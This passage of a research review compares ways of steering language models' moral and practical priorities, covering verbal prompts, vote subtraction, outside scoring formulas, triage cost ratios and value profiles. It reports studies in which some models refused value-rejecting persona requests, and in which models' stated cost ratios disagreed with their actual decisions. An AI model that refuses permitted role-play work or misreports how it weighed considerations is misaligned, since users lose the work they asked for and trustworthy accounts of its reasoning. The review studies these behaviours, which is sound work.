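The verbal prompts in this comparison originated in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), also from the software company Kitware. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 medical emergency scenarios in which the right choice depends on the decision-maker's priorities. In one, an ambulance crew has just loaded an injured man when they learn that he is an armed robber and that the shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for only one patient. Someone who gives high priority to continuing care for current patients takes the robber, while someone who gives it low priority unloads him and takes the clerk.

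The scenarios also cover five other priorities: fairness, moral desert (favouring patients who deserve help more), following protocol, avoiding risk and utilitarianism. For each of the six, Hu and colleagues wrote one prompt describing a decision-maker who ranks high on it and another describing one who ranks low. With Llama 2 13B, the best model they tested, these prompts produced the intended choice 79.6% of the time for high targets and 76.1% for low ones, compared with about 50% without them. The prompts did not help Falcon 7B, a weaker model.

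They then added a voting step in which the model answered five times with the intended prompt and five times with the opposite one, and each answer to the opposite prompt subtracted a vote from the option chosen. Suppose the model chooses the robber all five times when the prompt asks for high continuing care, but chooses the robber three times and the clerk twice when it asks for low continuing care. A simple majority would select the robber in both cases. With subtraction, the low target gives the robber 3 − 5 = −2 votes and the clerk 2 − 0 = 2, so the clerk wins.

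Subtraction removes much of the model's default preference and leaves the effect of the instruction. It raised accuracy to 83.0% for high targets and 86.4% for low ones. Without subtraction, using five answers to the intended prompt was no more accurate than using one.

Adams and colleagues took the majority of five answers to the intended prompt and did not use subtraction, so scoring beat a weaker version of prompting than the one already available. Subtraction helped most with low targets, where their prompts struggled, so it might have narrowed the gap between prompting and scoring.

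However, subtraction suits a test in which high and low requests always have different right answers. With two options and equal numbers of answers, it gives opposite verdicts for the two requests unless there is a tie. Ana might want more weight on autonomy but still think the verdict should stay the same when the health risk is severe. Subtraction would reverse the verdict even if the wording had only a slight effect.

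### Triage with Kaleido and with newer models

Kaleido did much better on these medical scenarios than on the Reddit questions. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), a study from the same company, used Kaleido's relevance and valence scores to choose between the options. Averaged over the six priorities, the largest version of Kaleido made the intended choice 82.6% of the time. Four prompted models, including Llama 3.3 70B, scored between 65.7% and 75.3%.

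The average counts each priority equally, even though some had few scenarios, with only three for following protocol. Kaleido also leads when each scenario counts equally. Based on the percentages, it made 103 of 124 choices as intended, while no prompted model made more than 91. On fairness, however, Kaleido scored 50% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 83%, though there were only six scenarios.

These prompted models answered once, without the subtraction step. Hu and colleagues used a model from 2023, and their high and low results on the same scenarios average 84.7%, slightly above Kaleido. On this dataset, scoring beats a single prompt but does not clearly beat the best prompting procedure.

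Kaleido's two results could differ for several reasons, which neither study separates. The options in the medical scenarios were written to contrast on a stated priority, and their labels were meant to be obvious, while the Reddit replies came from chatbots and often differed in several ways at once. Adams and colleagues also used Kaleido's valence scores without its relevance scores, so a value that hardly applied to a reply could count as much as one that was central to it.

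*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expanded the medical set to 200 scenarios. It had models list the relevant facts about each option, score each fact's importance and use the scores to calculate the best option. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made the intended choice 79.3% of the time with this method and 69.3% with the best prompting method, which took the majority of three answers.

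Almost all of the gain came from low targets. GPT-4o chose the "low" option 14.5% of the time with no instruction about priorities, and a simple prompt asking for that option raised this only to 22%. The majority vote reached 49.5% and the stepwise method 68%. With a small Llama model, the stepwise method raised accuracy by 15 points on low targets but lowered it by 14 on high ones, so it mostly spread the errors more evenly between the two. Chen and colleagues did not try subtraction either.

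The model knew the target when it set the importance scores, so their method is not numeric reweighting. The model also seems to have done at least some of the arithmetic itself. In one of their error examples, it correctly calculated totals of 1.26 and 1.17 for two options, then recommended the one with 1.17. A formula outside the model would have picked the higher total. But when people checked 80 cases step by step, they found the most errors in scoring and filtering the facts, and an outside formula would not correct those.

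### Requests for a moderate amount

High and low levels are easier to put into words than the levels in between. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, using newer models and the subtraction method. GPT-4 and GPT-5 chose insurance plans for three invented customers, each with a risk tolerance of 0, 0.5 or 1. The study compared them with an older kind of program, which estimates the risk tolerance behind each plan from similar past cases and picks the plan whose estimate is closest to the customer's risk tolerance.

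Overall accuracy was almost identical, at 89.5% for GPT-5 and 89.2% for both GPT-4 and the older program. But the prompted models were nearly perfect for the two extreme customers and much worse for the moderate one, where the overall figure implies roughly 70% accuracy. The older program did better for the moderate customer.

Mainali and colleagues suggest that it is hard to describe moderate risk tolerance without using words that also fit the extremes. The subtraction step may also have contributed. For the moderate customer, it subtracted votes for the plans the model chose for the two extreme customers, which would penalise the right plan whenever it was also right for one of those customers.

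This matters for someone with a moderate request, such as giving autonomy slightly higher priority. The result is only suggestive, though, because choosing insurance is not a moral judgment. The older program had also learned from 5,000 labelled examples, while the language models had none, and the older program's scores did not come from a language model.

### Weights compared with direct choice

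Unlike the experiments above, those in *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a formula with adjustable weights, though for choosing flights, headphones and university exam timetables rather than for moral judgments. For each task, a person described what they wanted in ordinary language and ranked their favourite options.

In one method, a language model turned the description into weights on features such as price and journey time. A formula outside the model scaled each feature from 0 to 1, calculated weighted totals and picked the option with the highest total. The model was then shown that option and revised the weights, over 25 rounds. In the other method, the model received the same description, picked one option from each of several small batches, and then chose among those picks.

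The better method depended on whether a weighted sum could represent the person's preferences. To measure this, Jovine and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the top option was among the person's ranked favourites. This happened 34% of the time for one set of flights, where the weights did best, but only 0.15% of the time for the exam timetables. Direct choice was more reliable across the four sets of options.

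They also changed the description for one task, a request for headphones that originally included a strict budget and features the buyer insisted on. Dropping these requirements raised the share of random weights that found a favourite from 5.5% to 24.4%, and the weighted method improved significantly. Direct choice did well with both versions. Strict prohibitions expose the same weakness in a weighted sum, and this experiment measures its effect.

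The ranking for each task came from a single person, and the model chose the weights, so a bad result could come from the weights or from adding up the weighted scores. But the comparison shows that an outside formula can apply its weights perfectly and still pick something the person doesn't want.

### Finding the values that apply

A verbal profile can also fail because it contains too much. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a user and asked which of two replies that user would prefer. The full description had about 200 statements of values, based on answers to the World Values Survey, and four statements about preferred writing style. The best model chose correctly about 75% of the time. With only the statements that applied to the question, accuracy was above 99%.

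The second figure is partly a product of the design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given just the relevant statements. The drop with the full profile is still informative, since the models had all the relevant statements and often failed to use them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with different data. Models reached at most 75% without a user's profile and about 98% to 99% with the criteria that applied to the question, but adding the raw profile did not close the gap.

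In the *EVALUESTEER* test, all six models also favoured style over values, by an average of 33 percentage points, when one reply matched the user's values, the other matched their preferred style, and the prompt did not say which mattered more. The bias remained when the profile contained four statements about values and four about style. A user could therefore get advice in her preferred style that conflicts with her values.

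Neither benchmark tested a formula outside the model. Scoring one consideration at a time would keep style out of the total, and relevance scores could filter out values that don't apply. But the result would then depend heavily on relevance, the score on which Kaleido agreed least with people.

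## Experiments that write the numbers into the prompt

A 2026 experiment on emergency triage tested a single trade-off between two kinds of error. Several recent models closely followed the numbers written into the prompt, while others adjusted only partly or hardly at all. The two main tests with many values gave less orderly results, and neither shows that changing one number in a profile shifts moral verdicts by the requested amount.

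### Recovering a trade-off from a model's choices

Yamin and colleagues gave models 1,248 descriptions of patients, based on cases that doctors had written. In one, a 58-year-old former smoker has passed red urine once, without pain, and now feels fine. The experiment had three steps:

1. The model estimates the probability that the patient needs emergency care now. There is no mention of costs in the prompt.
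2. In a separate conversation, the model reads the same description and answers yes or no to whether the patient should go to the emergency department. This time the prompt gives a cost for each error, such as 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, and asks for the decision with the lowest expected cost.
3. The researchers calculate the cost ratio that best explains the model's yes-or-no answers, given its probabilities from the first step. They then compare this recovered ratio with the one in the prompt.

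Each cost ratio implies an exact rule. Suppose a patient has a probability p of needing emergency care, and a missed emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of p × r, and sending the patient to hospital has an expected cost of 1 − p. The model should therefore refer the patient when p × r is greater than 1 − p, which means:

p > 1 / (1 + r)

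With a ratio of 5:1, the threshold is 1/6, so the model should refer anyone whose probability is above about 17%. The experiment used seven ratios:

| Cost of a missed emergency : cost of an unnecessary visit | Refer above | A patient with a 30% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1:100 | 99% | Stays home |
| 1:10 | 91% | Stays home |
| 1:5 | 83% | Stays home |
| 1:1 | 50% | Stays home |
| 5:1 | 17% | Goes to hospital |
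| 10:1 | 9% | Goes to hospital |
| 100:1 | 1% | Goes to hospital |

This rule is a weighted sum with two terms. The chance of an emergency counts in favour of referral with weight r, and the chance of a wasted visit counts against it with weight 1.

The third step uses the same formula in reverse. A model that refers patients above 25% and keeps the others at home behaves as though r were 3, because 1/(1 + 3) is 25%. Only the ratio of the weights matters, as in any weighted sum. Real models don't switch so consistently at one probability, so the researchers fitted a curve for the chance of referral at each probability and took the threshold from it.

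The decision alone would not show how much weight a model gives to an emergency, because a model that sends a patient home may have rated an emergency unlikely, or may have rated one quite likely but given it too little weight.

### How closely models followed the ratio

The researchers tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning (how much a model works through before answering). GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning turned on followed the requested ratio closely across most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. With reasoning off, the recovered ratios for GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed and stayed high, meaning the models kept referring cautiously even when prompted to avoid unnecessary visits.

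The two Claude models, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, fell short mostly at the extreme ratios. If a model received a ratio of 100:1 but behaved as though it were 20:1, its threshold would be about 5% instead of 1%. It would then keep patients between 1% and 5% at home, against the instruction.

It isn't clear why the Claude models responded more weakly. They may not fully follow extreme instructions, especially instructions to treat a missed emergency as a hundred times less serious than a wasted visit. Measurement error could also explain part of the gap, since a threshold of 1% or 99% is hard to estimate unless many patients have probabilities close to it.

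The models did no better when the prompt gave the threshold directly, for example by asking for a referral at 9% or above. The weaker models therefore seem to have had trouble applying a number to a case. Converting a ratio into a threshold was probably not what held them back.

A single ratio also did not explain every decision. For most models and prompts, 80% to 100% of decisions agreed with the rule implied by the model's own probabilities and recovered ratio. A model can therefore have the right ratio on average and still depart from it in up to one in five decisions. The 1,248 descriptions also cover far fewer than 1,248 separate medical problems, because many are versions of the same story with different details, such as the patient's race or sex.

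The same group had got weaker results a few months earlier, with mostly older models. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The models could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision, and the prompt gave a penalty for each error and for deferring. The recovered ratios usually moved in the right direction, but many undershot or overshot the target, and a minority moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, Llama 4 Scout the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek R1 the most likely to move the wrong way.

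They also checked whether these misses affected decision quality. They predicted how much each prompt would reduce costly errors if the model adopted the requested costs exactly, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs each model had adopted. Most of the shortfall therefore came from models adopting the costs imperfectly, not from erratic choices.

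In one condition of the diagnosis experiment, the prompt gave the true probability of the illness. This should have changed the models' beliefs but not their priorities, yet the recovered costs also changed, and the models became less likely to defer. Similarly, if Ana tells the model that her father has a 5% risk of a dangerous reaction, the model may also change how much weight it gives to autonomy. A weight stored outside the model would stay the same, although the new fact could still affect the scores of other considerations.

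Asking a model how it weighed considerations is an unreliable way to check. When Yamin and colleagues asked the models in the diagnosis experiment to state their own cost ratios, the stated ratios matched 24% to 60% of their decisions, while ratios inferred from their choices matched 61% to 82%. If Ana asks the model how much autonomy counted in its advice, it may confidently give a number that has little to do with the advice.

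Triage is a favourable case for prompted weights. There are only two errors to weigh, both on the same scale. The prompt named the rule to apply, and the model had to estimate only one probability, which has a clear meaning. Ana's case has at least four considerations, with no common unit for betrayed trust and damaged health. A model that follows "5 to 1" in triage may not follow "autonomy 0.6, health 0.3, honesty 0.1", and this experiment did not test weights like these.

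### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program outside the model can apply the same rule by comparing the model's probability from the first step with 1/(1 + r). This is numeric reweighting with two considerations, and it follows the requested ratio exactly because the threshold is part of the program. It would eliminate both the weaker response of the Claude models and the near lack of response from GPT-5-mini without reasoning.

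But the rule depends on the model's probabilities, and most of the models in the triage experiment were poorly calibrated, so their estimates did not match how often patients needed emergency care. Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance of needing emergency care for each patient in a group where 30% need it. With a ratio of 5:1, the program would keep them all at home because 10% is below the threshold of 17%, although the doctors who chose the ratio would have wanted patients with a 30% risk in hospital.

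Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from cases that doctors have already reviewed. The doctors name a ratio, and a program tries different thresholds on those cases and keeps the one with the lowest total of errors, weighted by that ratio. In the example above, it would choose a threshold below 10%. This method works without correcting the probabilities, as long as the model gives higher numbers to patients at higher risk and the relation between its numbers and the real risk stays stable. The models met the first condition well on the 576 cases with clear-cut labels, where a randomly chosen emergency got a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time.

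In the triage experiment, the researchers plotted the best fixed thresholds on the same graphs as the prompted decisions but did not formally compare the two methods. Capable models could reach most of the same trade-offs through prompting alone. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same cases that appear on the graphs, which makes the outside rule look better than it should. They conclude that a hospital could use either method. The outside rule is better at tracking a stated ratio by construction, but the experiment doesn't show which method is better at sending the right patients to hospital.

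*JudgeProfile* (2026) includes a more direct comparison, although it concerns the quality of chatbot answers, not moral verdicts. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, judged which of two answers was better. One method gave it a written rubric with the six most important attributes of a good answer. The other kept the model's judgments of those six attributes fixed and combined them outside the model, using weights fitted to earlier examples. Accuracy was 63.8% with neither method, 66.8% with the rubric and 68.6% with the outside weights. Using twelve attributes raised accuracy with the outside weights to 69.2%.

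The rubric improved the model's accuracy, but the similarity between the model's implied weights and the target weights fell from 58.9% to 54.2%, where 100% is a perfect match. The improvement apparently did not come from the model adopting the intended weights.

### Value profiles drawn from a population

Russo and colleagues used their numbered value profiles to reproduce the split of opinion in a community, not to follow one user's priorities. Their 1,618 dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. To make it harder for models to rely on memorised threads, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and kept only the rewrites it no longer identified as coming from the forum.

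Each dilemma had 32 human judgments on average, and the model answered it as many times as people had. If 60% of people call an action acceptable and the model does so 95% of the time, the gap is 35 percentage points. Without steering, the best single models had average gaps of 23 to 25 points, and a mixture of ten models had a gap of 22. Models did worst on the dilemmas that most divided people. Russo and colleagues found that even the best models often gave the same answer to these dilemmas almost every time, usually "acceptable".

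Demographic personas did not help. One prompt gave the model an age and a gender taken from those forum users had reported. The other gave it scores from −1 to +1 for age, gender and political leaning, which the researchers had inferred from the other forums each commenter used. The gaps were 29 and 27 points, respectively. The paper does not say which model played the personas, which weakens the comparison. The Claude models had gaps of 29 to 33 points without a persona, so if one of them produced these results, the personas would seem to have had no effect or helped slightly.

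The method that did help, Dynamic Moral Profiling, works as follows:

1. The researchers count how often each of 60 values comes up in the reasons people gave for their judgments.
2. For each topic, such as money or family, they draw a mix of values that stays fairly close to the overall mix but can differ from it.
3. For each human judgment on a dilemma, they draw a small profile from the topic's mix, for example three values with importance numbers that add up to 1.
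4. They put the profile in the prompt, tell the model to be guided entirely by it, and ask whether the action is acceptable.

For a dilemma about paying for a brother's degree, one profile might be family 0.5, responsibility 0.3 and autonomy 0.2, and the next might be justice 0.6, compassion 0.3 and stability 0.1. The model answers once for each of 32 such profiles, and the split among its answers is compared with the split among human answers.

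The average gap fell from 22 points to 8 on the original dilemmas, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new ones that were not used to build the list of values. The models also gave more varied reasons when they had profiles. Their ten most common values made up 51% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 82% without profiles.

The largest improvement came on the most contested dilemmas, where the gap fell from 31 points to 5. But matching an even split takes little understanding of values. If these are the dilemmas where the majority was below 60%, tossing a coin 32 times for each would give a gap of only about 8 points. Even a model whose probability of answering "acceptable" was exactly right would miss by about 7 points because of sampling noise, so the reported 5 is surprisingly low.

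Answering by coin toss would miss the human split by 35 to 45 points on dilemmas where people mostly agree. The overall average gap was 8 points, so the profiles did more than make the answers random. They could still have worked just by varying the prompt. If a model leans only slightly towards "acceptable", a different list of values each time might tip some of its answers the other way, whichever values are on the list. If it leans strongly, the list may make no difference. This would bring the model closer to the human split both where people disagree and where they mostly agree, even if the model did not use the numbers as intended.

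A control with shuffled weights could test this explanation. It would keep the numbers but attach them to the wrong values, so a profile of family 0.5 and autonomy 0.2 might become punctuality 0.5 and tradition 0.2. If the gap shrank just as much, the content of the profiles would not matter. The 2026 version reports no such control.

Another result suggests that the content matters to some extent. The researchers used the same sampling procedure to make profiles from the six moral foundations, and these did not improve on the unsteered mixture of models. Adding numbered values to a prompt is therefore not enough by itself. But six categories also allow less variety than 60 values, which could explain the failure equally well.

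The second result is that the gap varied with how far each topic's mix of values could depart from the overall mix. It was 8.0 points at the setting the researchers chose, 18.2 when topics could vary very freely, and 14.2 when they could hardly vary. The benefit therefore depends on how the profiles are drawn. The smaller improvement on new dilemmas may be a better guide to how well the method would work elsewhere.

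Even a perfect match to the human split would not show that the model tracks a changed weight. Suppose 20 of 32 people call an action acceptable, and so do 20 of the model's 32 answers. Those totals would still match if the model had answered "acceptable" for some profiles that implied "unacceptable" and made the opposite mistake equally often. Nobody checked whether each profile led to the verdict it implied. The importance numbers also come from how often people mention a value, which is different from how much it counts when values conflict, since people may rarely mention safety and still let it override everything else.

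For Ana, the relevant test would raise autonomy from 0.2 to 0.4, keep the dilemma and the rest of the profile fixed, and check whether the verdict moved towards the side that autonomy favours. Russo and colleagues could have run this test with their procedure, but they did not.

### Asking for stronger and weaker values

Kim and colleagues varied the strength of a request across ten models, 32 values and 500 questions. In a typical question, the model had to choose between giving money to charity and spending savings on a luxury. The four strength levels ran from +2 to −2, but the models received them as the words "strongly values", "slightly values", "slightly rejects" and "strongly rejects". The experiment therefore tests graded verbal prompts, and a model might respond differently to the numbers themselves.

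Another model placed each answer on a scale from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to +10 (strongly supports it) by ranking it against texts with known scores. The effect of steering was the difference between this score and the score of the answer given without steering.

The same request affected models very differently. Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 shifted substantially in both directions. GPT-4.1 and several others shifted moderately, and Phi-4 and Claude 4 shifted little, especially when prompted to reject a value. These models are now one or more generations old, so the ranking may no longer hold.

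The effect also depended on the value. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Prompts could raise hedonism, but it was hard to lower. Models expressed security strongly by default, so there was little room to raise it. A user who sets two values to "strongly" may therefore get a large change in one and almost none in the other.

Requests to reject a value often weakened models' support for it without reversing it. In one set of questions, models told to reject conformity still averaged +4.7, well on the side of supporting it. When the prompt asked them to reject two components of conformity (following rules and avoiding upsetting other people), the average fell to −1.7. A direct request did reverse support for benevolence, bringing the score to −3.3. The effect of a negative request thus depends partly on how specifically the prompt describes the value.

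Some models refused requests with negative weights, most often at −2. Claude 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss refused more than most. Claude 4 declined to answer as someone who rejects the well-being of people close to them. Phi-4 seldom refused on such values, but suggested splitting the money between the charity and the luxury. Both responses count as weak steering, although only Claude's makes clear to the user that the model has not followed the request.

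Qwen3 responded more oddly to the same request, donating the money when most other models kept it. It reasoned that a person who rejects the interests of those close to them would want those people to suffer for the choice. A model can thus try to follow an instruction about a value and reach the opposite verdict from other models, because the instruction doesn't specify how the value applies to the case. A scoring method would show this as an unexpected valence score, which the user could inspect.

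Kim and colleagues then asked for several values at once. With two similar values, the effects roughly added up, and asking for more of one than the other shifted the balance as expected. With opposed values, models tended to favour one over the other. When models were prompted to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one value typically fell sharply while the other fell less or even rose slightly.

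With five values at different strengths, the result depended mainly on which value was set to +2. Some prompts combined strong support for universalism (concern for all people and for nature) with strong rejection of benevolence (concern for people one knows). Because the two values are related, the universalism instruction usually had the stronger effect, and benevolence moved towards neutral instead of becoming negative. Conformity sometimes fell even when the prompt was meant to increase it, because it is in mild tension with universalism. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also reports inconsistent effects from prompts that ranked 16 values in words.

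Some of this interference is reasonable. A hundred-word answer can't strongly express five values, and a person who cares a great deal about universalism may care less about conformity. The scores also measure how strongly an answer expresses a value, not how much that value counted in the decision. The interference is still a problem for someone who wants to adjust one priority and leave the others alone. If Ana moves autonomy from "slightly" to "strongly", honesty may lose influence that she meant it to keep.

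Requests also changed the answers to questions that had little to do with the requested value. Kim and colleagues compared the questions closest in meaning to each value with those furthest from it, and found that steering changed the answers to both by similar amounts. The models apparently brought the requested value into almost any topic. In numeric reweighting, a low relevance score would prevent this.

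Value profiles did somewhat better than group labels in a separate test. Kim and colleagues built a profile for each of 22 demographic groups from 5% of the data in a US opinion survey, and used the profiles to steer three models towards each group's most common answers. Average accuracy rose from 56.6% with a prompt that only named the group to 59.1% with the profile for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4, and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. Phi-4 improved by 13 points on religious groups, but GLM-4 lost almost 4 points on regional ones. The profiles contained information from the groups' own survey answers, which the labels lacked, so the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from describing people by their values.

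## Experiments that name a value to put first

When a prompt names a value, recent models' judgments usually shift towards it. There is much less evidence that they shift by the right amount, and naming one value can also change judgments on other matters.

### What "prioritize autonomy" leaves open

An instruction to prioritize autonomy doesn't specify how much more weight autonomy should get. In Ana's case, equal weights narrowly favoured telling the doctor, and the verdict flipped once autonomy's weight passed 1.125. "Prioritize autonomy" could mean a weight of 1.1, which leaves the verdict unchanged, or a weight of 2, which reverses it. It could also mean a strict ranking in which autonomy overrides the other values whenever it is relevant.

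The instruction also doesn't specify what autonomy should outweigh, or in which situations, so the model has to decide. Ana may want autonomy to outweigh honesty but never her father's life. She may want it to decide the matter before a routine check-up, but not when the doctor is about to prescribe a medicine that is dangerous with alcohol.

Telling the model which values should count for less seems to help. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments, the prompt named two values to favour and up to two others that were relevant to the question but unimportant to the user. When they removed the second list, the advice matched users' values less well. The short prompt also worked better than a description of the user's priorities on all 19 values in the questionnaire.

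### Moving in the intended direction

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions that set one value against another. One question was about a government plan to monitor all personal data to prevent terrorism. Each model answered neutrally, then as a person on each side, which for this question meant a security official and a civil-rights activist. GPT-4o then scored how far each answer supported each value.

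If steering works, a value should score highest when the role favours it, lower in the neutral answer and lowest when the role opposes it. This held for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, with ties in four more. For GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it held for all ten values. But these scores are averages over many questions, and a security official would be expected to argue for security. The result shows that current models can take a side on request, but it doesn't show that they can give a value slightly more weight.

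Older results were worse: *DailyDilemmas* (2024) tried to change GPT-4-turbo's priorities with system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message) and found them generally ineffective. In one case, a prompt favouring privacy and a prompt favouring the disclosure of knowledge both moved the model towards privacy.

Some small models still hardly respond to such prompts. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave six freely downloadable models a Norwegian questionnaire that scores each of five moral foundations from 6 to 36. One prompt described a person who cares most about protecting the vulnerable and treating everyone fairly. Another described a person who cares most about loyalty, respect for institutions and tradition, and who puts the community before individual wishes.

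The size of the effect is the rise in the average score for loyalty, authority and purity from the first prompt to the second, plus the fall in the average score for care and fairness. The largest possible total is 60. Gemma 4 scored 32.6, and two Qwen3 models scored 21.9 and 20.0. An 11-billion-parameter version of NorMistral, a model specialised in Norwegian, scored about 11.5. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 1.8, and the smallest Qwen model scored 0.4.

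The three weakest models had also failed an attention check, which had one question that a careful reader would rate low and one that they would rate high. Yet these models' unsteered scores were close to the Norwegian averages, because they gave similar answers to every question. Someone looking only at average scores could have mistaken them for the models closest to Norwegian opinion. Qwen3-8B, one of the three models that responded most strongly to the prompts, passed the check 99% of the time with the normal answer scale but only 30% when the researchers reversed the numbers.

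Even a large shift in questionnaire answers is weak evidence that a model's moral judgments have changed. If a prompt says loyalty matters and the next question is whether loyalty matters, the answer shows little more than whether the model can repeat its instructions. *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory*, a bachelor's thesis by Lekkerkerker (2026), therefore compared what three very small models said about a value with what they chose to do in a matching scenario. Lekkerkerker gave them 64 profiles that marked each of six moral foundations as high or low. Some profiles reduced the number of cases in which a model endorsed a value but acted against it, or the reverse. Only 20% of the profiles did so for the Llama model and 25% for the Gemma model, compared with 70% for the Qwen model.

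Value prompts can affect actions, though not always as one would expect. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), models prompted to prioritize avoiding harm gave 39% less in a donation task than models prompted to prioritize loyalty, although a harm prompt might seem likely to make them more generous.

*Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of changing the value rankings of eight models: direct instructions, rubrics, examples, scenarios, persuasion and personas. Scenarios had the strongest effect, and the rankings of large models shifted much more than those of small ones. This makes large models easier to steer, but it may also make them easier to shift by accident, for example through the way Ana tells the story of her father.

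### One value against another

A model's default choices limit how far a prompt can move it. If it already chooses safety 90% of the time, a prompt asking for more safety can raise that by at most ten percentage points. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by measuring "conditional steerability", the share of the possible shift that a model makes when steered towards one value and away from another.

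Suppose a model with no instruction favours self-esteem over safety in 40% of cases. A prompt favouring safety lowers this to 10%, which is 30 of the 40 points it could fall, so steerability towards safety is 0.75. A prompt favouring self-esteem raises it from 40% to 70%, which is 30 of the 60 points it could rise, so steerability towards self-esteem is 0.5.

Lee and colleagues measured this on 345 long dilemmas written by people, mostly from business, journalism and medicine. In one, a bank clerk will lose her job over a mistake unless the bank takes the money back from a customer's account without consent. The prompt describes a "Character A" who sees the point of both protecting colleagues and asking for consent, but puts one first. The model then predicts whether Character A would find the action acceptable.

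Models were harder to steer away from a value they already favoured. The correlation was weak overall, at −0.24, but much stronger for the Qwen and Llama models, at −0.63 and −0.55. It was not statistically significant for the Mistral, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 models. Larger models were more steerable overall, while smaller ones were more likely to be easier to steer towards one value than the other.

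A model gets a perfect score on this measure only if the named value wins every time. That suits someone who wants a strict ranking, but a model that correctly applied a modest increase in weight would score lower. The measure therefore shows the direction and extent of the steering, but not whether a value has received too much weight.

Another part of the same study comes closer to testing how much weight each value gets. When the character put one value first, GPT-5 gave the expected verdict 95% of the time. When the character held both values equally, the expected answer was "ambiguous", but the models often picked a side. GPT-5 answered "ambiguous" only 24% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 51%, and the best model, a large Mistral, 63%.

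Some of those verdicts may be defensible. In a weighted sum, equal weights don't guarantee a tie, because one value can be much more at stake than the other. If Ana cares equally about honesty and her father's health, a fatal drug reaction could still make his health the deciding factor. But the people who checked the dataset agreed almost perfectly on the expected answers, so the descriptions probably conveyed real indecision.

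Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, wrote 379 requests that put two values in tension, such as asking how to remove a wasp nest without professional help. They kept each request the same and reversed a rule in the system prompt about which value came first, which isolates the effect of the instruction well. Another model then scored how far the answer preserved each value.

Under the same rule, the five small models tested sometimes kept the value that came first and sometimes sacrificed it. For three of the sixteen pairs of values, which value the rule put first largely predicted whether a model would break the rule. This suggests that models tended to favor the same value in those pairs regardless of the order.

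### Longer rankings

*Mind the Gap* found that ranking more values in the prompt often made steering worse. The researchers asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract and turned each model's answers into a ranking. They put this ranking in the system prompt and had the model choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. They then checked whether the ranking implied by its choices had moved closer to the one in the prompt.

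A few small models improved modestly, many others got worse, and the Claude models got worse consistently. This is surprising because each model was following its own stated ranking, which should have been easy. But the rankings may not have reflected the models' preferences well. They excluded comparisons where a model answered "depends" or "equal preference", and when those answers were allowed, models gave them in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons.

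The number of values may explain part of the failure. *Mind the Gap* cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, in which a ranking in the system prompt improved alignment by about 23% when there were three values but only about 4% when there were six. These percentages are gains from adding the ranking, not rates of correct choices.

Liu and colleagues also found that models favoured protective values when they had to pick one of two options, but shifted towards personal values when they could answer freely. So even if a ranking works on a multiple-choice test, the model may have different default values in a conversation, which matters for Ana because she wants advice in prose.

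### What else changes

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, tested whether value prompts also affect models' political answers. They told each of 12 models that it strongly endorsed or strongly rejected a moral value, then gave it the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 political statements. The test places answers on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10.

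The table shows the average difference between endorsing and rejecting each value. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards authoritarian positions.

| Value in the prompt | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −7.3 | −5.5 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −4.3 |
| Loyalty | +1.0 | +8.6 |
| Authority | +2.9 | +9.1 |
| Purity | +0.8 | +7.2 |
| Utilitarianism | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Deontology (acting on duties and rules) | −2.2 | +0.9 |

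Care and fairness moved the models towards the economic left and the libertarian side. Loyalty, authority and purity moved them strongly towards authoritarian positions but had less effect on their economic positions. These differences are larger than a user would normally see, because they compare endorsing a value with rejecting it rather than with leaving it out.

Not all of this movement is a side effect. People who value authority tend to be more conservative, and care is relevant to questions about welfare. Numeric reweighting would also change political verdicts wherever the model scored the value as relevant, though the user could see which scores caused the change. But if Ana asks for more care in advice about her father, she isn't asking the model to change its answers on economic policy, and she may not notice that it has.

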